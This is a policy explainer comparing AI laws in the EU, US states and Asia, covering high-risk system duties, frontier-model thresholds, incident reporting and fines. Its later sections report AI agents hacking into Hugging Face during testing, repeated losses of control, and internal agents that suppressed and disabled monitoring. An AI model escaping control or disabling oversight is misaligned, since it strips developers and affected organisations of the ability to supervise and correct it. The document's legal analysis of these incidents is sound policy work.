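- give the supermarket clear instructions, including the tool's limitations
- design the tool so that people can oversee it and overrule its rankings
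- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- run a quality management system, with written procedures and named responsibilities

These requirements are much more detailed than the OECD's principles, but they mostly concern the firm's procedures. The firm must test the tool against measures and thresholds set in advance, which it largely chooses itself. It must also judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act sets no maximum error rate and doesn't specify which of the two "fair" ranking tools the firm should build.

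The firm then carries out a conformity assessment to check that the high-risk system meets the requirements before sale. For recruitment tools, and in six of the other seven areas of Annex III, the firm does this alone by reviewing its own quality system, documentation and design process. Some biometric systems need an assessment by an outside organisation (a "notified body" in EU law). AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the relevant product law.

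| Step | Who does it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the tool is high-risk | Software firm | National authority, if it asks |
| Assess conformity | Software firm | No outside body before sale |
| Sign a declaration and add the CE mark | Software firm | No outside body before sale |
| Register the tool in the EU database | Software firm | Anyone can read the entry |
| Oversee the tool in use and keep its logs | Supermarket | National authority, if it inspects |
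| Monitor performance after sale | Software firm, using information from customers | National authority, if it inspects |
| Report serious incidents | Software firm | National authority |

The table covers the case where the firm built its tool on another company's model, so a national authority, rather than the AI Office, is in charge.

The supermarket has to follow the firm's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the tool, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it suspects the tool is putting people's rights at risk, it must tell the firm and the authority and stop using it. Public bodies and some private deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using such a tool, but an ordinary supermarket doesn't have to.

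The Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious damage to property and a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If the firm discovered that its tool had unlawfully marked down women, it would normally have at most 15 days to tell the national authority. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A rejected applicant can also complain to the authority, but the Act creates no right to compensation.

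### Rules for general-purpose models

The developer of the large language model inside the ranking tool must follow a separate set of rules. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, give information to the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

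A few models also count as posing "systemic risk", meaning that their unusually strong capabilities could cause large-scale harm. Their providers must test them, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. A common rule of thumb multiplies three numbers to estimate the total: six, the number of parameters (the values that the model learns), and the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

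6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24

That is just under the threshold. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same data would pass it. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that the model doesn't pose such risks. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the list.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the threshold of 10^25 operations is less useful than it looks, because only a few frontier developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses it. This is a minor problem for original developers, since few others come close to the threshold and those that do have to plan and pay for the computing power. A more serious weakness is that computing power is only a rough guide to danger.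 A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one and get much of its ability with far less computing. The Commission can add such models to the list, which helps only if the AI Office notices them.

### The Code of Practice

The Act describes these duties in a few paragraphs. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

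Signing the Code is voluntary. A signatory can use it to show that it complies with the Act, although the Code doesn't create the legal presumption that a harmonised standard would. The Commission also takes a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign must use other adequate means to show that it complies.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta refused to sign and that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the AI Office's first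 formal questions to companies. These suggest that the Office expects a company either to have signed or to meet the contents of all three chapters in another way, so Meta and xAI may gain little by refusing.

The safety and security chapter requires each signatory to write a safety framework, send it to the AI Office and follow it. The framework must define levels of risk and explain which of them the company would accept. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored did badly on this point. Before releasing a model, the company must also give the AI Office a report on its risks and safeguards, and it must normally let independent outsiders evaluate the model.

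Signatories must always consider four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's own policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but Anthropic must still assess that risk because it is a signatory.

The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

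But each company still writes its own framework and decides what level of risk is acceptable. The main difference from the voluntary system is that the AI Office can now question those decisions.

### Fines and powers

The maximum fine for giving authorities misleading information is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, which is lower than the maximums for banned practices and breaches of the high-risk duties. For all three kinds of fine, large companies face whichever figure is higher, and small and medium-sized ones whichever is lower. If the supermarket chain has an annual turnover of €10 billion and the software firm €20 million, the supermarket could be fined up to €300 million for breaking the high-risk rules and the software firm up to €600,000.

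The Commission itself fines providers of general-purpose models, through the AI Office. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing a request for information can by itself lead to a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office has had its full powers over these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model for testing, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal technical talks with companies the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where these talks aren't enough.

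The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A second channel lets firms that build on a general-purpose model report its provider, so the software firm could complain if its supplier withheld information about the model.

### The first cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said they went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

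*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Commission is investigating how AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into Hugging Face and other outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel of 60 independent experts to discuss loss-of-control incidents (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin as early as this month. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under the rules for general-purpose models.

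Any case over these incidents will raise the difficult legal question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same question. The Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model goes on the market. The model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so OpenAI has a strong argument that the Act didn't apply.

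The Commission could point out that the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to deal with risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use, a duty that would mean little if everything before release were exempt. It could also point out that the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and that the attacks hit real organisations. But the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape doesn't fit that definition well. The Commission's position would be stronger if a company had been testing a model already on sale, because the exclusion covers only work before release.

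If the companies win this argument, the EU's main law on AI will barely cover one of the most serious kinds of incident so far. The exclusion serves a good purpose because it lets universities and start-ups experiment without doing paperwork for products that may never exist. Other laws, including those against hacking, still apply. Legislators could keep the exclusion for ordinary research and still require developers of the most capable models to contain them during testing.

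The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and 40 of the Office's 140 employees work on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The Office can call in independent experts to evaluate a model. The rules for doing so took effect on 10 August and also give companies the right to see the file and respond to preliminary findings (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

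### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act just before these powers began. Sources give different adoption dates because the process had several steps. The European Parliament (2026) approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026, while the law firm Cooley gives 29 June as the date of final adoption. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, dates the regulation 8 July, when the institutions signed it. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

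| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Office's powers over those models; disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI for sexual images without consent and child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by older systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, postponed from August 2026 |
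| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, postponed from August 2027 |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities |

The 2030 date applies only to high-risk systems that public authorities use and that are already on the market when the high-risk rules start. A city council that buys a new ranking tool in 2028 will get no extra time. Some summaries, including Cooley's, give the 2030 date for all high-risk systems that public authorities use.

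The new ban, in force since 2 December, covers AI that makes realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if its system is designed to make such material, or if the system lacks adequate safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without much technical work. A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system in order to make such material.

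The ban gives the EU a more direct way to deal with cases like that of xAI's chatbot Grok. When manipulated sexual images appeared on the social network X in January 2026, the Commission had to investigate under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Other changes mostly reduce companies' work:

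- AI in machinery will mainly follow the EU's machinery law, to which the Commission must add suitable AI requirements.
- Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI to a sufficient level. They must take measures to support that understanding.
- Simpler paperwork and special limits on fines now extend to "small mid-cap" companies. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives their limits as fewer than 750 employees and either €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets.
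- The AI Office has taken over the supervision of AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can carry out inspections and recover its costs from companies that broke the rules.

The Commission also wanted to drop the requirement that providers register systems they consider exempt from the high-risk rules. Parliament and the member states kept the requirement but simplified it. Without registration, the public and the authorities would have had no easy way to find out who was using the exemption.

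### Gaps in what the Act covers

Even when all its rules apply, the Act won't cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes or runs them. The usual justification is that the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so if a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and a police force, the Act covers the police's use. But some of the most dangerous uses of AI remain outside the Act, and the Council of Europe's treaty doesn't fill the gap because it also excludes national defence.

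Critics also object that most high-risk providers assess themselves. The software firm has an interest in finding that its tool complies, just as AI companies have an interest in judging generously whether they kept their own promises. Still, self-assessment is normal in EU product law, and cheating is riskier for the provider here than under a voluntary commitment. The firm has to sign a declaration and keep its documentation for ten years, and it risks a fine if an authority later finds that the tool never met the requirements.

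That deterrent works only if national authorities carry out inspections. Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council, which represents companies that test and certify products, told Euronews (2025) that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. The TIC Council's members would gain from more outside assessment, but the Commission has also warned that enforcement depends on countries giving their authorities enough resources.

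The exemption from high-risk status has the same weakness as self-assessment, and it requires less paperwork that might discourage abuse. In recruitment, the exception for profiling prevents most of this abuse. The weakness matters more for systems that influence decisions without evaluating individuals, such as one that summarises long case files for a judge. The provider could call this a preparatory task, even though a bad summary might change the judgment.

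### Is the Act too complicated to work?

Raposo argues nearly the opposite, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that its faults lie in its design. Most of the harmonised standards are unfinished. They are also meant to cover fields as different as healthcare and policing, so a standard that suits one may be almost useless in another. Few notified bodies can assess a product under several EU laws at once. The Omnibus lets one body handle the combined assessment, but this helps only if there are enough qualified bodies.

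Raposo is also unimpressed by regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new AI under an authority's supervision. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith is safe from fines, but it remains liable for any harm it causes and gets little else in return for the scrutiny. Countries now have until August 2027 to open one, a year later than planned, and the AI Office will run another for the whole EU.

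Raposo argues that this complexity hurts fundamental rights as well as business, because uncertain rules favour companies with the money and lawyers to deal with them. The shortage of notified bodies won't affect the small software firm, which doesn't need one, but the firm still has to work out what "sufficiently representative" data means for supermarket managers, whereas a large competitor can hire people to do that.

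Missing standards are a weaker excuse for delay than they seem. Caroli points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that standards are voluntary and that companies can show compliance in other ways. Caroli considers the member states' delays a more substantial factor, because the law can't work without national authorities. On this view, governments helped cause the problem and then gave companies more time because of it.

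### What the delay costs

The Good Lobby, a civil-society group, argues that "a delay is not a solution" and that the Omnibus may have complicated matters. Raposo agrees that it mainly prolongs uncertainty for everyone. In the Omnibus's defence, rules without standards or working authorities would have burdened the most conscientious companies first, while companies that ignored them would have faced little risk of enforcement. The extra 16 months for Annex III systems will be worthwhile if standards bodies and governments use them to finish their work. However, the Omnibus sets fixed dates, so the rules will start in December 2027 even if that work is unfinished.

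For some applicants the delay could last much longer than 16 months. The high-risk rules don't apply to a system already on the market when the rules start, unless its design changes significantly afterwards or public authorities are meant to use it. Cooley says this exemption covers the whole model or type, so a provider that sells one copy before the rules start can go on selling identical ones. The Omnibus postponed this cut-off along with the start date.

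If the software firm launches its ranking tool in November 2027 and doesn't change its design, it can therefore keep selling the tool to supermarkets without meeting the high-risk requirements. Most software changes too often for this to last indefinitely. But the firm would have a reason to delay a major redesign, even one that made the rankings fairer.

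## What do laws in the United States and Asia require?

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, so its main laws on frontier models come from the states. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. In Asia, China checks many AI services before the public can use them, South Korea has a broad law with small fines, and Japan has a law with no fines.

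### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, deals only with catastrophes. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

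- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

The law therefore does not help an applicant whom the ranking tool treats unfairly, though New York City and Colorado have separate rules on discrimination by such software.

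Anyone who trains or starts training a frontier model is a "frontier developer". The heaviest duties apply only to large developers, meaning those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was more than $500 million in the previous year. A start-up below that threshold that trained a frontier model with investors' money would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it wouldn't need a safety framework.

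A large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it will:

- set thresholds for catastrophic abilities and test models against them
- review its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- use outsiders to assess risks
- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- identify and respond to serious incidents
- manage the risks of using its own models, including models that get round oversight

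The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards and decides how much to involve outsiders. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, notes that legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to the bill in July 2025 but later removed it.

Most importantly, the law requires a company to follow the framework it has written. A company that ignored the framework it had promised in Seoul risked mainly embarrassment, but in California it now risks a fine. A company can still drop a promise, as Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

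When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outsiders were involved. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This ban gives prosecutors a more specific basis for a case than the general consumer laws they have used so far.

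Developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal on the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will send legislators and the governor an annual summary that leaves out the companies' names.

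SB 53 gives strong protection to a small group of whistleblowers, employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give employees who use it monthly updates.

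An engineer on another team who came across the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. A fine of that size is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. The EU could fine the same company €15 million or more for breaking its rules on general-purpose models.

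### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and legislators later amended it to resemble California's SB 53 more closely. Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three states use nearly the same definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and a catastrophic risk. The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, audits and fines.

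| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

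John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The speed of change is a good reason not to write a particular safety test into law, but it doesn't justify making a company the only one to check whether it followed its own framework.

The Illinois audits address that problem. An independent auditor will have to examine each large developer's compliance every year, and the law has rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the report. Under the White House accord, by contrast, an auditor's findings can stay with the company's board. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says New York's legislature passed a similar requirement but removed it after months of negotiations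 in which industry had heavy influence. Technology companies also lobbied hard in Illinois, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them.

The Illinois auditors will compare a company's conduct with its own framework. They could catch a developer that skipped a test it had promised, but a developer that promised very little would easily pass.

### A model that Europe covers and California doesn't

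Computing thresholds can put the same model under one law and outside another. Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb for training operations, six times the parameters times the tokens, gives:

6 × 4 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 3.6 × 10^25

That is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 for presuming systemic risk, but about a third of California's threshold of 10^26. A developer that sold the model in both places would have to meet the EU's extra duties for models with systemic risk, but SB 53 would require nothing for this model.

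With the same training data, the model would need more than about 1.1 trillion parameters to pass California's threshold. Further training could also push it past the threshold, because SB 53 counts the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the developer used another 6.5 × 10^25 operations for those, the total would be 1.01 × 10^26 and the model would count as a frontier model.

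California's higher threshold spares smaller developers some paperwork, but the state can't list a dangerous model that falls below it, as the European Commission can. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027. New York gave its regulators power to make rules themselves, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

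### Why OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face attack

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attack came from agents running on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. Arnold and Llerena, who use the case to argue for better information-sharing rules, write that OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities with its usual filters for dangerous cyber activity switched off. The attack involved about 700 agents, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

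SB 53 had been in force for more than six months. But at a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
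2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but the incident doesn't fit the third kind because nobody reported any deaths or injuries. The second kind includes cyberattacks without human oversight, but it requires a catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and nothing on that scale happened.

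The fourth kind comes closest to fitting the incident. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. But the models would also need to have deceived OpenAI, not just broken out, and their behaviour would have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Snow's answer suggests that the state didn't think the incident met those conditions.

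This is a serious weakness in a law meant to warn officials about emerging dangers. Officials can learn as much about a model from an escape that harms nobody as from one that kills someone, and they need to hear about the harmless escape before a fatal one happens. The best argument for a high threshold is that officials could otherwise receive too many trivial reports. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports California's allegation that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of those cases may have been minor, but 80 short reports would not overwhelm a state agency, which could concentrate on the few cases that reached other organisations' systems.

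A later case may fit the law better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did this deceptively and outside a test, the main question would be whether it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Because incident reports are confidential, the public can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed one.

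California's lawsuit over the attack relies on general state laws, including one on public nuisances. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a court to impose civil penalties and make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. OpenAI responds that the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company says it has since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

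The lawsuit shows that California can act even when SB 53 requires no report. But it took four months, and the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with mostly public material and refused to give full details of other incidents. A lower reporting threshold could have given officials some of that information without a subpoena.

### The risk ratings OpenAI didn't publish

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in a different way. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. In it, the company committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

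Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing tiers for any of them. The Midas Project counts these as at least three violations. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, says SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules but requires them to follow those rules.

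OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies. It assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to severe risks. It says the newer document explains how its existing practices fit particular legal requirements.

That answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, where the Preparedness Framework has its own thresholds and OpenAI published Astra's Critical rating. It is less reasonable for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the older framework includes no assessment of that risk. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments under their framework. A court would have to decide whether the system cards, the documents OpenAI publishes with its models, contain enough to meet that requirement.

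No court has ruled on the complaint. The Midas Project can't bring a case itself, because only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. If each of the three releases counted as one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million. The dispute is easy to investigate because OpenAI named four categories and three tiers, so anyone can look for the missing ratings.

### Calls to strengthen SB 53

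OpenAI opposed California's SB 53 before it became law, but in a request published on 21 August 2026, it asked the state to make the law stricter (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). The company wants developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, including conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

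This change would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face, but a definition limited to attacks on third parties would leave out a model that disabled its own developer's monitoring. Extending the law to unreleased models would also solve only part of the problem. SB 53 already covers some risks from internal use, and its harm threshold was the main obstacle to a report in July. Legislators could remove that obstacle by making any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems reportable, even if it caused no damage.

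State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have adopted his earlier, tougher bill, SB 1047, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill defined safety incidents to include a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The Hugging Face attack might have met that definition without any deaths. But SB 1047 also required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. That was one of its most controversial provisions, and none of the newer state laws includes it.

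OpenAI made its request ten days before California's legislative session ended, which left little time for an amendment. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to work on. It defends SB 53 as a first step that produces evidence for later laws. The Hugging Face case has provided some of that evidence, although OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed it voluntarily.

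### What the federal government does instead

President Trump's administration has mostly opposed state regulation of AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and dropped it. That December, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override state AI laws.

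An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and Congress hasn't passed the law the White House wants, so the three frontier AI laws remain on the books. CSIS argues that they could be a blueprint for a federal law because they share the same basic measures and the tougher state proposals have failed. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would require developers of leading models to disclose risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*.

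The administration became more concerned about frontier models in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software flaws on its own. An executive order in June set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their top models before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) explains that this access can begin up to 30 days before release and that the order expressly rules out a licensing requirement.

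The same month, on 12 June, the government issued a mandatory export-control directive that barred people who aren't US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had to withdraw both models and restored them on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to Lawfare's analysis, the result is a licensing system in practice.

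Export controls can stop a release within hours, which no fine under SB 53 could do. But Congress designed them to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, and they give developers no published safety standard to meet. A company can work out its duties by reading SB 53, but under export controls it has to guess which abilities will worry officials. The public also can't tell whether the government treats all companies alike. A published test with a right of appeal would remove much of the guesswork and still let the government act almost as quickly.

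### China checks services before release

China regulates AI through separate rules for particular technologies rather than a single law like the EU's. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, enforces most of them. The most important for chatbots are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and require providers to respect "core socialist values" and take steps to prevent discrimination.

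A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The company tests the model and submits the results, and officials may also test it with their own questions. The process is officially a filing, but it works much like a licence because a company can't normally launch the service until officials accept it. The regulator reported that 346 generative AI services had completed the process by the end of March 2025.

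China's security standard for these services sets numerical thresholds, which most Western instruments lack. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. OpenAI's framework, by comparison, set no minimum refusal rate for Astra.

A test with precise numbers can still be a poor measure of safety. The Chinese standard covers discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing, but political content is a central concern. A model can pass by refusing to discuss criticism of the government. The test is also little help in judging whether a model would escape its developer's control.

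Since 1 September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated text, images, sound and video. Content that could confuse people must carry a label they can see or hear. Providers must put a hidden label in the file's data, and online platforms must check for it and warn users about content that appears to be AI-generated.

The penalties come mostly from other Chinese laws. Officials can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service. Since January 2026, the amended Cybersecurity Law has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious breaches. Suspension is usually a bigger threat than a fine for a company that depends on Chinese users.

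These rules would do little to protect the supermarket's applicants. The Interim Measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they probably wouldn't cover a ranking tool that only the supermarket's managers use.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and is closer to the EU's approach. It names "high-impact" uses, including recruitment, loans, healthcare and public services. A company that provides AI for these uses must manage risks, prepare explanations of the system's results, arrange human oversight and keep records. Companies must also tell users in advance when a product relies on high-impact or generative AI, and must label AI-generated content.

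The Act would therefore cover the firm that sells the ranking tool. The supermarket would probably count as a user of the tool, and the Act places few duties on users. It places extra safety duties on developers of models that were trained with at least 10^26 operations and meet other conditions, such as posing a serious risk to people's lives or rights.

Companies can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a local representative when the law requires one, or ignoring an official order to stop or correct a breach. A company that neglected its risk management would normally receive an order before it faced a fine. The government promised a grace period of at least a year, so companies should not face fines before late January 2027. Until then, the science ministry is concentrating on guidance.

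Japan chose to promote AI rather than restrict it. Its AI Promotion Act has applied in full since 1 September 2025. The Act created a national AI headquarters led by the prime minister and required a national plan, which the cabinet adopted that December. It asks companies only to make an effort to cooperate with government policy. If AI harms people's rights, the government can investigate and give guidance or advice, but it can't fine anyone under the Act.

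Japan's other laws still apply, so an applicant in Tokyo could use employment or data protection law against a supermarket that discriminated. The AI Promotion Act could help by prompting an official investigation. But Japan has no equivalent of the EU's coming requirement that the software firm check its training data for bias before selling the tool.

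## What do the instruments require on bias?

Most AI rules on bias require companies to look for it but don't say how much is too much. New York City's law on hiring software is the most specific about method because it prescribes a calculation, but employers can keep using a tool whatever the result. The EU's rules for high-risk systems cover many more uses but let the company choose the calculation.

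### What Europe will require

Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data that a provider uses to train and test a high-risk system. From December 2027, the firm that sells the applicant-ranking tool will have to keep track of where its data came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, and what the firm assumes the data measures. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also suit the people the tool will rank and the setting in which customers will use it.

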